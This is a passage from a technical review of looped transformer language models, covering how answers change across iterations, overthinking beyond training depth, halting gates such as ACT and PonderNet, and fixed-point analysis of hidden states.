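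Accuracy can also stay nearly constant while most answers change. On 128 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Huginn had 28 right at iteration 1 and 27 right at iteration 32, but 103 of its answers were different. Of these, 22 went from wrong to right, 23 from right to wrong, and 58 from one wrong answer to another. Many of the changes were probably between guesses, because 27 out of 128 is below the 25% expected from random choice. Luo and Yu got these results by scoring the letter of each option. When they scored the full text of each answer instead, on a different set of 32 questions, Huginn got 49% right. A curve of accuracy against depth therefore depends on how the experimenter reads the model's answer.

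The scores behind an answer often keep changing after the answer has settled. Suppose three options score 5, 3 and 1, and later iterations add 2, 3 and 5, giving 7, 6 and 6. The first option still leads. The third gained 3 on it, which is more than the first option's original margin of 2 over the second, but the third started 4 behind. The second started 2 behind and gained only 1. An option keeps the top score if no rival gains more on it than that rival's original gap.

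Luo and Yu used completed runs to find the earliest depth at which the remaining score changes were provably too small to change the answer. Their test checked each lower-scoring option separately, comparing its gap to the top option with only the changes that narrowed that gap. This depth came earlier, by 22.5% to 34.4% of the total depth, than under a test that ignored only shifts common to all options. Their test cannot stop a loop early because it requires the final scores, but it explains why large score changes late in the loop can leave every answer unchanged.

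### Whether harder inputs use more depth

In the eight language models, these measures mostly didn't change with problem difficulty, although they should if loops do more work on harder problems. The number of top-choice changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of MATH's five levels. The one exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where changes per token rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

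Small models trained on controlled tasks give the opposite result. Popescu and colleagues found that a model's predictions stayed uncertain for more iterations when a modular-arithmetic expression had more operations. The link was even closer in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where looped transformers received the rules of a small machine that changes state with each input symbol, followed by up to 32 symbols, and had to give the machine's state and output after each one. The answer for symbol k first became correct at iteration k.

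These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "harder" means different things in each. A MATH level describes a whole problem, and the language models wrote out their solutions, so a harder problem may take more tokens without each token being much harder to predict. In the controlled tasks, the models could not write out intermediate steps, so every extra step had to happen inside the loop. Huginn's exception fits this explanation, since multiplying longer numbers takes more steps per written digit.

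The MATH result therefore shows that these models don't revise the average token more often when the problem is harder. But a solution may contain only a few tokens that need several unwritten steps, so the average is weak evidence about those tokens. A better test would pick them out and group them by the number of steps they need. Even then, the number of iterations per step could vary. Sesodia and colleagues found that most of their link-following models handled about one link per iteration when they had enough iterations, and several per iteration when they didn't.

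### Why an early decision doesn't make later iterations idle

Percentages of tokens can mislead when one wrong token makes an answer wrong. If 11% to 24% of tokens are still undecided after the first iteration, a 200-token solution has 22 to 48 undecided tokens, which may well include the digits the answer depends on.

The probabilities also keep changing after the top token has settled. Olszowiec and colleagues measured the change between successive iterations with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In Ouro, Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo-2, between 73% and 88% of the total change came after the decision iteration. These shifts had no direct effect on the output because the researchers always took the model's top token. They would change what a model writes if it sampled its tokens at random, as chatbots usually do.

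The strongest reason is that other positions read the state. Zhou and colleagues tested this by freezing each position's state as soon as its symbol's answer became readable, while the rest of the network continued. Even among models whose answers had stayed correct through dozens of extra iterations, accuracy on the last symbol fell from 100% to 4.1% in one group and to 6.3% in another.

The frozen positions still gave their own answers correctly. Position 3 was the first to fail, and by then the only disruption was that position 1 had missed one update, which would have come after its answer was already correct. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers saved the answers outside the network without freezing the states, or when they froze the states two to four iterations later.

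A separate network for solving mazes behaved the same way. It solved none of 32 mazes when each cell was frozen as soon as its answer appeared, but all 32 when freezing was delayed by four iterations. The experiments don't establish what the extra updates contribute. The transformers had no explicit marker of position or iteration, so the changing state may have provided later positions with information about their place in the sequence.

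A state can also become too old for the network to use. In one of the networks that Liang and colleagues trained to follow chains of relations, an intermediate result was still readable 97% of the time after further iterations, but the network's score for the next step fell from 0.650 with a fresh copy to 0.038 with the old one. Researchers can't determine when the rest of the network is using a state just by finding an early decision or an answer that stays readable.

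### Running past the training depth

Iterating beyond the training depth can turn right answers into wrong ones, which Bansal and colleagues named "overthinking" in 2022. Zhou and colleagues point out that accuracy may fall with depth because the network never computed the answer, computed it and then lost it, or kept it in a form that later steps can't use.

Models trained only on the last symbol's answer got it right every time at iteration 32, but only 61% of the time at iteration 33 and 22% at iteration 64. The answers for earlier symbols were also correct at their own iterations and then lost. Reading all 32 answers at iteration 32 therefore finds no example completely right, which makes the network appear to skip the intermediate steps. The network did use those intermediate answers. Copying in the state at symbol 8 from another run, at iteration 8, changed all 24 later answers to match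 the other run's continuation in all 237 test pairs.

Training largely determines whether a model keeps its answer over further iterations. When Zhou and colleagues trained on one randomly chosen symbol per example instead of always the last, the model kept 99.8% of its final answers at iteration 64. Varying the number of training iterations also helped, raising accuracy at iteration 64 from 30% to 86% with the same average amount of computation. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, Kolokolov (2026) found a similar benefit in language modelling. When a model trained with two, three or four passes was run at twice its trained depth, its log-loss rose by only 0.038 nats. With a fixed number of training passes, the loss grew without limit beyond the trained depth even though the direction of the hidden state converged, so a state that appears to settle can still give worse and worse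 predictions.

Other remedies penalise a large spectral radius during training or leave training unchanged. In *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026), a large language model inspects the trained network, diagnoses why its accuracy falls and edits the weights that read out the answer.

In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) recorded a looped network losing correct answers to hard Sudoku puzzles as it kept iterating. They ran TRM, which has seven million parameters, for 72 updates. It solved 62.2% of puzzles after 468 layer executions but only 58.1% after 1,872. Of the empty cells it had filled in correctly by the halfway point, it later changed 20.9% to a wrong digit at least once. It also lost 19.7% of its completed solutions within 36 updates of finding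 them.

TRM passes only its newest state to the next iteration, so one bad update can erase earlier progress. Li and colleagues instead passed on a running average of the states, with learned weights. The new version lost none of its solutions over the same interval and solved 90.9% of puzzles at the greater depth. This supports their explanation that new states overwrite good ones, though the two networks were trained separately.

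Some loops deteriorate less sharply. *SanSi* (2026) reports that a looped decision model trained with eight iterations fell from 72.0% to 70.1% between iterations 8 and 16. On tasks with more reasoning steps than the training examples, sixteen iterations were no better than eight.

Claims of improvement at greater depth need to be checked against the training depths because, as Le and colleagues note, a gain counts as extrapolation only at depths the model never saw in training. Olszowiec and colleagues did not run any re-read model beyond its average training depth, so their finding that re-read loops don't get worse with more iterations is not evidence about excessive depth.

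### Longer problems

Extra iterations are most attractive when they let a network solve longer problems than it trained on. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that this is possible for a graph problem, but only within a finite range set by the difficulty of the training problems and the depth used in training.

Liang and colleagues studied where such a window ends. They trained networks on chains of up to 12 tokens, with a starting point and up to 11 relations to follow. At position 14 of a 20-token chain, the network that re-reads its input still took the correct step 94% of the time. On 30-token chains, its accuracy averaged 5.5% over steps 12 to 19.

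Those steps were the same in both cases, so the longer input must have damaged the computation. To locate the damage, the researchers ran the network on just the first 20 tokens and copied the state at the answer position into the 30-token run at the same iteration. Accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%. The state holding the current result had deteriorated, but the network's ability to take the next step was mostly intact.

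These networks rarely correct their own errors, so even a small error rate compounds over many steps. If each step fails 2% of the time and the network never recovers, it completes 12 steps correctly 78% of the time and 29 steps 56% of the time. Accuracy falls faster when the per-step error rate also grows with length, as it did in these networks.

Success on longer problems does not prove that the network follows the intended steps. One of the tasks repeats the update "multiply by the next number, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50". If the next number is 10, then 3 becomes 31, and so does 8, because 81 leaves a remainder of 31. A network can therefore reach the right answer without working out whether the earlier value was 3 or 8. Liang and colleagues found networks that solved longer versions of this task although most of the early intermediate values were hard to find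 in the networks' states. When the divisor was a prime such as 19, which rarely allows shortcuts of this kind, both of their designs usually failed to generalise at all.

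## Separating the halting rule from the computation it stops

Most of the measurements so far came from loops run to a fixed depth. A model with a halting gate stops at different iterations for different tokens, so its output depends both on the computation that forms the answer and on the gate that picks the iteration. Most designs train the two together, which makes them hard to separate afterwards.

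### Adaptive Computation Time

PonderNet-style gates, the kind Ouro uses, grew out of a method that Graves introduced in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). The networks there read a sequence and can update their state several times at each position before moving on. After iteration t, a halting unit turns the state h(t) into a number between 0 and 1:

a(t) = σ(w · h(t) + b)

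Here w and b are learned, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loop adds up these halting values and stops at the first iteration, N, where the sum reaches 0.99. The threshold is slightly below 1 so that the loop can stop after a single iteration, since a sigmoid never quite reaches 1.

Each iteration before N gets its halting value as a weight. Iteration N, the last one, gets the remainder, R, which makes the weights sum to 1. If the halting values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the running sums are 0.1, 0.6 and 1.4, so the loop stops at iteration 3. The remainder is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4.

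The network does not simply use its last state. It passes on a weighted average,

0.1 h(1) + 0.5 h(2) + 0.4 h(3)

and averages its outputs in the same way. To discourage long loops, training adds a ponder cost, τ(N + R), to the prediction loss, where τ sets the price of computation. N only changes in whole steps and has no useful derivative, so training treats it as constant and reduces R by raising the earlier halting values. In the example, raising the second value from 0.5 to 0.89 brings the sum to 0.99 and stops the loop one iteration sooner. The results depend heavily on τ, and Graves found no obvious way to choose it.

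The averaging complicates interpretation. If one output score is −2, 1 and 4 at the three iterations, the network returns a weighted average of 1.9, which it didn't compute at any iteration. Patching h(2) can change the output through its own share of the average, its effect on h(3), and its effect on the weights. Graves assumed that a mixture of two states also mixes what they represent, and expected the problem to fade as training concentrated the weight on one iteration. A researcher can check whether the weight is concentrated by looking at its distribution across iterations.

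However, a large weight does not guarantee a large influence. Graves also tried penalising the expected number of iterations under a probabilistic version of the weights. Networks trained this way learned to set the first halting value just below the threshold, keep the next ones at zero, and stop much later. With a first value of 0.98 and a stop at iteration 10, the expected count is about 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, although the loop runs ten times. The networks also learned to produce much larger vectors at the last iteration, so it dominated the average despite its tiny weight.

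Stopping times are also a poor measure of how many steps a task needs. When Graves trained networks to tell whether a list contained an odd number of ones, networks with a low time penalty found many correct solutions with widely varying running times.

### Gates that select one iteration

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the average with a choice of one iteration. Their gate outputs λ(t), the probability of stopping at iteration t if the loop has got that far. The overall probability of stopping there, or exit mass, is

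p(t) = λ(t) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(t − 1))

If the loop has a maximum depth, its last iteration can take all the remaining probability. The same three numbers as before, in a loop of at most four iterations, now give a different result:

| Iteration | Stop probability, λ | Probability of getting this far | Exit mass, p | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
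| 3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 4 | must stop | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

PonderNet stops at random according to λ and returns the prediction from that iteration. Ouro uses the same distribution but doesn't sample from it, and instead stops once the cumulative probability reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 stops this loop at iteration 2, 0.9 at iteration 3, and 0.95 at iteration 4. With either method, the answer comes from a single state that a researcher can examine.

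Training minimises

Σ p(t) ℓ(t) + β KL(p ‖ π)

where ℓ(t) is the loss of the prediction at iteration t. The second term penalises exit distributions that differ from a chosen prior, π, and β sets its strength. Banino and colleagues used a geometric prior, which favours early exits. In one test its average was ten iterations, but the trained network settled at about three. Ouro's developers used a uniform prior, which favours no depth over another.

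The average of the exit distribution can differ from the number of iterations the model runs. Suppose the exit masses are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The average is 1.9 iterations, under half the maximum, but a loop that stops once the cumulative mass reaches 0.9 runs all four. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, found this mismatch in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. When gates were trained on a mixture of all iterations, their predicted average was under half the maximum, but tokens ran almost every iteration under the standard stopping rule. They attribute this to the training loss, which never scores the single iteration where a token stops. Scoring every iteration instead fixed the problem, but only with a strong penalty favouring early stops.

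### How a gate shapes the states it selects from

The gate influences how accurate the prediction at each iteration becomes, as well as which iteration's prediction is used, because the training loss multiplies the error at iteration t by p(t). With the exit masses in the table, an error at iteration 2 counts 4.5 times as much as the same error at iteration 1 and five times as much as one at iteration 4. Training therefore improves the predictions at iteration 2 most, which makes iteration 2 a better place to stop.

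*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes a feedback loop that can make the gate collapse. Later iterations usually predict somewhat better, so the gate moves probability towards them. They then receive more training and improve further, until nearly all the probability is on the last iteration. The uniform prior is meant to prevent this. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found a different kind of collapse in binary-addition experiments, where PonderNet-style training was sensitive to the order of the data and often ended with a nearly fixed stopping distribution.

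If a forced-exit curve shows low accuracy at iteration 1 and high accuracy at iteration 3, the task may need three iterations, or the gate may have given iteration 1 so little weight that training never made its state usable as an answer. That state may still hold useful partial results, because it is trained indirectly through the later predictions that depend on it.

### Training the states without a gate

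Popescu and colleagues separated the two effects by training some models with no gate. They used expressions of up to ten operations in arithmetic modulo 23, where results wrap around after 22. Each operator comes before its operands, so "+ 15 − 20 3" means 15 + (20 − 3) = 32, which wraps around to 9. The models had four layers and ran up to six iterations. The input included no token for the expression's length, which would have made difficulty easy for a gate to estimate.

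In the models without a gate, the researchers fixed the weight of each iteration's loss in advance, which they called fixed-prior training. One version weighted all six iterations equally, and another used a geometric series with weights of about 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17, where the last is the remainder. The weights still affect the states, but they are the same for every input and contain no information about when to stop. After training, the researchers added a rule that stops once the top logit leads the second by a set margin.

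They compared these models with others whose gates were trained jointly with the network, using either a linear gate or a small two-layer MLP. The table gives D@95, the lowest average number of iterations at which a model reached 95% accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Loss weights or prior | Fixed weights, margin rule | Linear gate | MLP gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 1.38 | 2.80 | 3.58 |
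| Uniform | 2.19 | 4.49 | 4.30 |

The comparison favoured the gates, because the researchers picked the best β for each type. With the geometric prior, none of the gated models reached 98%, while the fixed-weight models reached it in 1.50 iterations. Stopping every input at the same iteration on the fixed-weight states reached 95% at an average of 2.5 iterations, fewer than either gate needed, although this varied considerably between runs.

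The gates could have done badly because they selected poor exits or because there were no good exits to select. Results with forced exits point to the second explanation. One jointly trained model reached 76.1% accuracy when every input was forced to run all six iterations and 75.4% when the gate set the exit, while a fixed-weight model scored 100% at its last iteration. The gate's selections therefore lowered accuracy by less than one point, and nearly all of the shortfall was already in the states. The gates did assign later exits to harder expressions, but the states there were often too inaccurate for this to help.

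Popescu and colleagues also froze the trained networks and fitted new gates to their states, which the gates could not change. On the fixed-weight states, the new gates came close to the final iteration's accuracy at a much lower average depth, so they were capable of learning a good rule. On the states from joint training, new gates, whether linear or MLP, did no better than the original ones.

This is strong evidence about small models on one task. The result was weaker on a second task, finding the parity of up to 40 bits. Every method reached about 99% accuracy, and the fixed-weight models needed 1.2 to 1.3 iterations on average, compared with 1.4 to 2.4 for the gated ones. Fixed weights can also make the later states worse, as they did when a geometric series put half or more of the weight on the first iteration.

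The evidence from Ouro is more mixed. Popescu and colleagues could not retrain it, so they compared its gate with simple stopping rules on its existing states, using six benchmarks and two model sizes. In the twelve comparisons, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate five times, used fewer iterations seven times, and did both three times. The five gains in accuracy were all 0.3 percentage points or less, from single runs. The gate was more accurate with fewer iterations in two comparisons, and equally accurate with fewer iterations in a third. So Ouro's gate performs about as well as a rule based on confidence or on how much the state moves, but the comparisons don't show whether joint training harmed Ouro's states.

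Some designs avoid the problem by training the gate last. *RecurTrace* (2026) trains the loop, freezes it, and then fits only a linear halting head. Ouro's second training stage also froze the language model while training the gate, but the model's states had already formed under the gate's weights in the first stage.

### How late trained gates fire

Olszowiec and colleagues compared the iteration where each answer token became final with the iteration where the gate fired.

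| Model | Delay in iterations | Average iteration where the gate fires | Average iteration where the token is final | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopUS-1.7B | 16.62 | 18.66 | 2.05 | 20 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4.07 | 5.86 | 1.79 | 6 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 3.82 | 5.58 | 1.76 | 6 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 3.34 | 4.78 | 1.44 | 6 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 3.20 | 4.71 | 1.51 | 6 |

In every model, the gate fired long after the top token had stopped changing. Someone who looked for the answer's computation just before the exit would be several iterations too late in Ouro and more than sixteen too late in LoopUS.

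The size of the gap depends on what counts as firing. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a gate as firing at the first iteration from which its stop probability stays above 0.5. Ouro instead stops when the cumulative stop probability reaches a threshold. A gate that gave 0.3 at every iteration would never fire by Olszowiec's definition, but its cumulative probability would reach 0.51 at iteration 2 and stop a loop with a threshold of 0.5. In all four Ouro models, the average firing iteration by that definition is later than iteration 4, where a normal run ends. When Popescu and colleagues used the cumulative probability, with thresholds chosen for each benchmark, Ouro's gate stopped after 2.5 to 3.9 iterations on average.

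Ouro's second training stage may explain part of the delay. It teaches the gate a target probability of continuing,

σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

where I is the amount by which the latest iteration reduced the loss, or zero if it didn't. A reduction of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. But when the iteration didn't help at all, the target is σ(−0.25), or 0.44, so the target for stopping never exceeds 0.56. Even a gate that matched its targets perfectly would only just pass 0.5, and only for tokens that had almost certainly stopped improving. Popescu and colleagues tried a similar objective on their frozen arithmetic models, and it also produced later exits than PonderNet-style training.

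When the gate halts late, the extra iterations may still be useful, because other positions may use a position's state after its own token prediction has settled. Late halting also does not show that the gate allows harder problems more iterations to finish. In Ouro-1.4B, the iteration at which the gate's value was highest differed by only 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH.

### Which parts of the state determine when to stop

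A gate's output shows when the loop stops but not how the network kept track of time. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) traced how small networks without a halting gate did this. The networks copied a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times, as instructed, then stopped by producing an end-of-sequence token. They received no input after the instruction, so, as in a carry loop, the state had to hold everything, including how much was left to copy.

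The network outputs the end token when that token scores higher than every other token. Until then, the scores don't show when the network will stop, although its state already determines when it will. Dräger looked for this information by comparing runs that copied the same sequence a different number of times.

In recurrent networks with one layer of 128 units, the state tracked how much work remained rather than how much the network had done. A network that had made two of four copies was in nearly the same state as one that had made one of three, since both had two copies left. The distance between such states averaged 0.165 times the distance between states one copy apart. A linear readout from two directions in the state recovered much of the variation in the number of remaining steps (R² between 0.73 and 0.98 in the five networks).

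Dräger then used a linear map plus a constant, fitted on other sequences, to change the state at the boundary between two copies to what it would be with one fewer copy left. The rest of the network was unchanged. The network stopped one copy early and produced the whole shortened output correctly for 94.4% of new sequences.

Linear state-space models, which update their state by a fixed linear map, solved the same task differently. Their state consisted of 64 pairs of numbers, each rotating at its own fixed rate like the hand of a clock. During copying, the pairs' effects on the end token's score mostly cancelled out. Near the point where copying should end, the effects lined up and the end token had the highest score. Dräger tested this by rotating each pair's share of the difference between two runs by a random angle, which kept the share's size the same but disrupted the alignment.

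| Network and intervention | Stopped at the intended step | Copied symbols correct | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, fitted map | 99.5% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Recurrent, average change only | 82.9% | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| Recurrent, map fitted to shuffled targets | 45.6% | 4.9% | 0% |
| State-space, each pair rotated separately | 1.5–4.7% | 99.9–100% | 1.5–4.7% |
| State-space, all pairs rotated together | 26.8–31.6% | 100% | 26.8–31.6% |
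| State-space, fitted direction added | 91.1–97.6% | 99.8–100% | 91.1–97.4% |

The map fitted to shuffled targets stopped the network at the intended step almost half the time but destroyed the symbols being copied. Measuring only stopping times would have made it look like a partial success. Rotating the pairs separately preserved the copied symbols but disrupted the timing. Adding different multiples of the fitted direction set the number of copies anywhere from one to five, one more than in training, but failed at six.

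These networks are far smaller than a language model, and they stop by producing an end token rather than through a halting gate. Every sequence also had eight symbols, so the experiments can't distinguish a single countdown of remaining steps from separate records of the copies left and the position within a copy. The method still applies to looped models, where the timing signal may likewise be present well before the stopping score reflects it.

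### Running the loop with halting off and on

The cleanest first step is to run the model to a fixed depth with halting disabled, so that the gate still computes its values but doesn't act on them. This run gives the state and forced-exit answer at every iteration, as well as the iteration where the gate would have stopped. A second run with halting on shows what the model does in practice. Both runs should process the same text, because a single different word would change the computation on all the text after it.

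If a token's context is identical in the two runs, its computation should match exactly until the exit. If it doesn't, either the code has a bug or the token is attending to others that stopped early. Tokens that are still running may attend to stopped ones, so the software has to fill in the iterations that the stopped tokens skipped. Zhou and colleagues' freezing experiments showed how much damage filling them in can do.

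Halting also changes which tokens are included in an average. Suppose 80 of 100 tokens are easy and stop at iteration 2 with 90% accuracy, while the other 20 are hard and continue with 40% accuracy. The average accuracy of the tokens still running falls from 80% to 40% after iteration 2, even if no prediction changes. Turning halting off removes this false decline because the average then includes all 100 tokens at every depth.

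Researchers should align the states in two ways. Counting from the start compares iteration 3 of one token with iteration 3 of another, which suits computations that take a fixed number of steps. Counting back from the exit compares states that are the same number of iterations from stopping. Dräger's remaining-step signal is visible only when counting back from the exit, because runs with different instructions reach the same state at different times.

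Counting iterations back from the exit introduces its own bias. If the rule stops the loop when confidence is high, confidence will appear to rise towards the exit even when it only fluctuates, because every run ends at a high point. A useful control compares each token that stops with similar tokens that didn't stop at the same iteration, and follows both in the run with halting turned off.

The next step is to find what determines the gate's value. Ouro's gate is linear, so at any iteration only one direction in the 2,048-dimensional state affects that value directly. A researcher can swap the component along this direction between two runs. Swapping it only in the copy of the state that the gate receives changes the stopping time but not the loop's computation. Swapping it in the state that the loop carries forward also tests whether later iterations use that component. Researchers can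 then use probes on earlier iterations to find what predicts the eventual exit, and patches to test whether it causes the exit. An MLP gate has no such single direction. A confidence-based halting rule uses the same logits as the answer, so intervening on them can change both the stopping time and the answer.

Any patch to the carried state may move the exit as well as the answer. Noise at the start of the loop had opposite effects in two of the models that Olszowiec and colleagues tested. From the third iteration on, 22% to 44% fewer of Ouro-2.6B's tokens had a stop probability above 0.5, so the model tended to keep looping. In LoopUS, 25% to 54% more tokens passed 0.5. Four forced exits separate the effects of a patch:

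| | Exit where the original run stopped | Exit where the patched run stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original states | The original answer | Effect of the changed stopping time alone |
| Patched states | Effect of the changed state alone | The answer the patched model would give |

In the toy network, the patch flipped the answer at the original exit, but the halting rule added an iteration that restored the original answer. Reporting only the last cell would hide both the flip and the extra iteration.

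Experimental settings can also be mistaken for findings. In its main comparison, *RecurTrace* does not let its halting head stop before iteration 2, so an absence of one-iteration exits there is not evidence about the inputs. When a model generates several sequences in a batch that runs until its slowest token stops, the average stopping time understates the computation done. Wu, Heo and Tan found that a model without a gate was almost as good when compared at the computation actually done. They recommend reporting the iterations that tokens actually run, together with the threshold and the batch size.

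## Finding fixed points and cycles in the hidden state

A halting rule based on small changes works only if the state settles at a useful point. In the toy network, one line of algebra gave that point. A trained block's state has thousands of numbers, and its equations can't be solved by hand, so researchers look for fixed points numerically. In small recurrent networks, they have used maps of these points to explain how a network stores information and switches between answers.

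### Searching for points where the state stops

The standard method comes from Sussillo and Barak. For a loop with block F, it uses

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h) − h‖²

which is half the squared distance that one more iteration would move the state. (Their networks ran in continuous time, where the state's speed replaces F(h) − h.) Since q is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else, an optimiser can find fixed points by adjusting h, with the weights frozen, until q stops falling. In the toy network with x = 1, one iteration moves the state (1, 0) to (1.5, 0), so q is 0.125 there. It is about 0.01 at the state reached after iteration 4, and 0 at the fixed point (2, 0.4).

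Minimising q finds both stable fixed points and saddles, which are fixed points that attract the state along most directions and repel it along one or a few. Running the loop until the state stops changing also finds stable points, but almost never saddles. Saddles tend to lie on the boundary between two stable points, so they can help explain how a network ends up at one rather than the other.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three independent bits, each set to +1 or −1 by brief input pulses. They ran the search from 600 states recorded while the network worked and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check that the network used a saddle to switch a bit, the researchers raised the strength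 of one pulse in small steps. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until it passed the saddle and settled at the other memory.

Sometimes the optimiser stops where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak call this a slow point and analyse it too, because over a short run it can hold the state almost as well as a fixed point. The researcher has to choose the cut-off between the two. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) objects that these cut-offs are subjective and that linear approximations are not valid around slow points. Sussillo and Barak argue that the approximations can be valid within a ring around the slow point, far enough from it that the linear term outweighs the leftover motion but close enough that it also outweighs the curvature. A researcher can check this for a given network by comparing the linear prediction of the next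 state with the real one.

### Decay, memory and rotation

Near a fixed point, one iteration turns a small displacement d into approximately Jd, where J is the Jacobian at that point. If d lies along an eigenvector of J, the iteration multiplies it by approximately the eigenvalue λ. The time constant, 1/|ln |λ||, is the number of iterations the displacement takes to shrink to 37% of its size if |λ| is below 1, or to grow 2.7-fold if |λ| is above 1.

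| Eigenvalue | Size of a displacement after ten iterations | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | Decay: the loop soon erases it |
| 0.99 | 90% | Memory, with a time constant of about 100 iterations |
| 1.05 | 163% | Instability |
| −0.8 | 11% | Decay, switching sides at every iteration |
| Complex pair of size 0.95 and angle 60° | 60% | Rotation: a full turn every six iterations, slowly shrinking |

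Sussillo and Barak also studied a network that produced a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies its input specified. For each frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation with two unstable directions. In the linear approximation around this point, the eigenvalues for those directions gave a rotation rate that closely matched the output frequency, even though the state circled far from the point. Each fixed point existed only while the network received the matching constant input.

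The best-known case of memory comes from networks that read a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, searched for fixed points with the input switched off, starting from states the network had visited. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 along a curve, called a line attractor. If the state is pushed off the line, it quickly returns to it, but if it is pushed along the line, it stays where it ends up.

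The eigenvalues show how long the state keeps its position along each direction. The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words and the next two around 100, while the average review had about 175 words. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line, negative words the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. The state's position on the line was therefore a running total of sentiment. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism in four network designs and three datasets.

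### Applying the method to a loop

The sentiment network receives a new word at every step, while a looped transformer repeats its block on the same prompt. In a re-read loop, the researcher therefore has to hold the encoded prompt e constant during the search, and every prompt has its own fixed points.

The Jacobian's size is a bigger obstacle. The state includes the vectors of all the tokens, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 2,048 numbers each has a state of about two million numbers and a Jacobian with about four trillion entries. Causal attention makes the problem smaller. Each token's next state depends only on itself and earlier tokens, so the Jacobian is block-triangular. Its eigenvalues are therefore those of 1,000 matrices, each 2,048 by 2,048, that describe how one token's state affects its own next state. The entries that link different tokens don't change the eigenvalues, but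 they can make a disturbance grow for several iterations before it dies away.

Blayney and colleagues ran each model for 128 iterations and treated the last state as an approximate fixed point instead of searching for one. This method takes little compute but cannot find saddles.

### One fixed point for each layer

If a block leaves a state unchanged, every layer inside it also produces the same output at each iteration. For example, suppose a block has two layers, where the first adds 2 and the second halves the result. Starting from 2, the first layer gives 4 and the second gives 2 again. The block has a fixed point at 2, but the state alternates between 2 and 4 as it passes through the layers.

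In general, if a block consists of a first layer B₁ followed by the remaining layers R, a fixed point h satisfies R(B₁(h)) = h. Applying B₁ to both sides gives B₁(R(B₁(h))) = B₁(h), so B₁(h) is a fixed point of the loop that starts one layer later. Repeating this step gives a fixed point for every starting layer. A settled loop can therefore trace a closed path through as many different states as it has layers. When Blayney and colleagues plotted the states of retrofitted Llama in two dimensions, successive iterations followed the same path.

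Their main test used 256 GSM8K problems. For each layer, they measured the distance between its output at a given iteration and its output at the 128th. Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae-770M came close to their 128th-iteration outputs within a few iterations and stayed there, while Ouro-1.4B kept drifting. This distance has to reach zero at iteration 128 in any model, so a loop that settles is recognizable by a curve that drops early and stays flat, rather than one that keeps falling until the end.

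An average can also hide differences between tokens. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) counted a token in Huginn as converged once its state changed by less than 2% at every remaining iteration. Tokens converged at very different depths, and some took fewer iterations than tokens earlier in the same text. Convergence depth was only weakly correlated with position in the text (rank correlation 0.14).

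Blayney and colleagues' proof that attention patterns settle along with the state rests on a limit to how fast they can change. From one iteration to the next,

change in attention pattern ≤ (Bκ/√d) × change in the layer's input

where B is an upper limit on the size of the input, κ is the size of the product of the head's query and key matrices, and d is the dimension of the head. If Bκ/√d is 50, a change of 0.001 in the input can change the attention pattern by at most 0.05. The converse doesn't hold. Ouro's attention patterns stayed similar over eight iterations even though its state had not settled, and they shifted later.

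### Stages that repeat in every iteration

The layers of an ordinary transformer tend to specialise by depth. Roughly, some layers mainly mix information between tokens, middle layers build representations useful for classification, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues tested whether a loop spreads these stages across all its iterations or goes through every stage in each iteration.

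They measured mixing by the entropy of each token's attention weights, divided by the highest entropy possible at that position. The score is 0 if a head attends to a single token and 1 if it attends equally to all available tokens. Equal weights on two out of four tokens give log 2 / log 4 = 0.5.

The stages repeated in each iteration. Within an iteration, the mixing scores of retrofitted Llama's layers rose and fell much as they do across the full depth of ordinary Llama, with a correlation of 0.89, which is not surprising because the looped model inherited those layers. Parcae is stronger evidence because its developers trained it as a loop from the start, and its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those of a matching model trained for a single pass. The correlation between Ouro-1.4B and Llama was 0.47. In Ouro-2.6B, each half of the block goes through the stages separately, probably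 because its developers built it by duplicating the smaller model's 24 layers partway through training.

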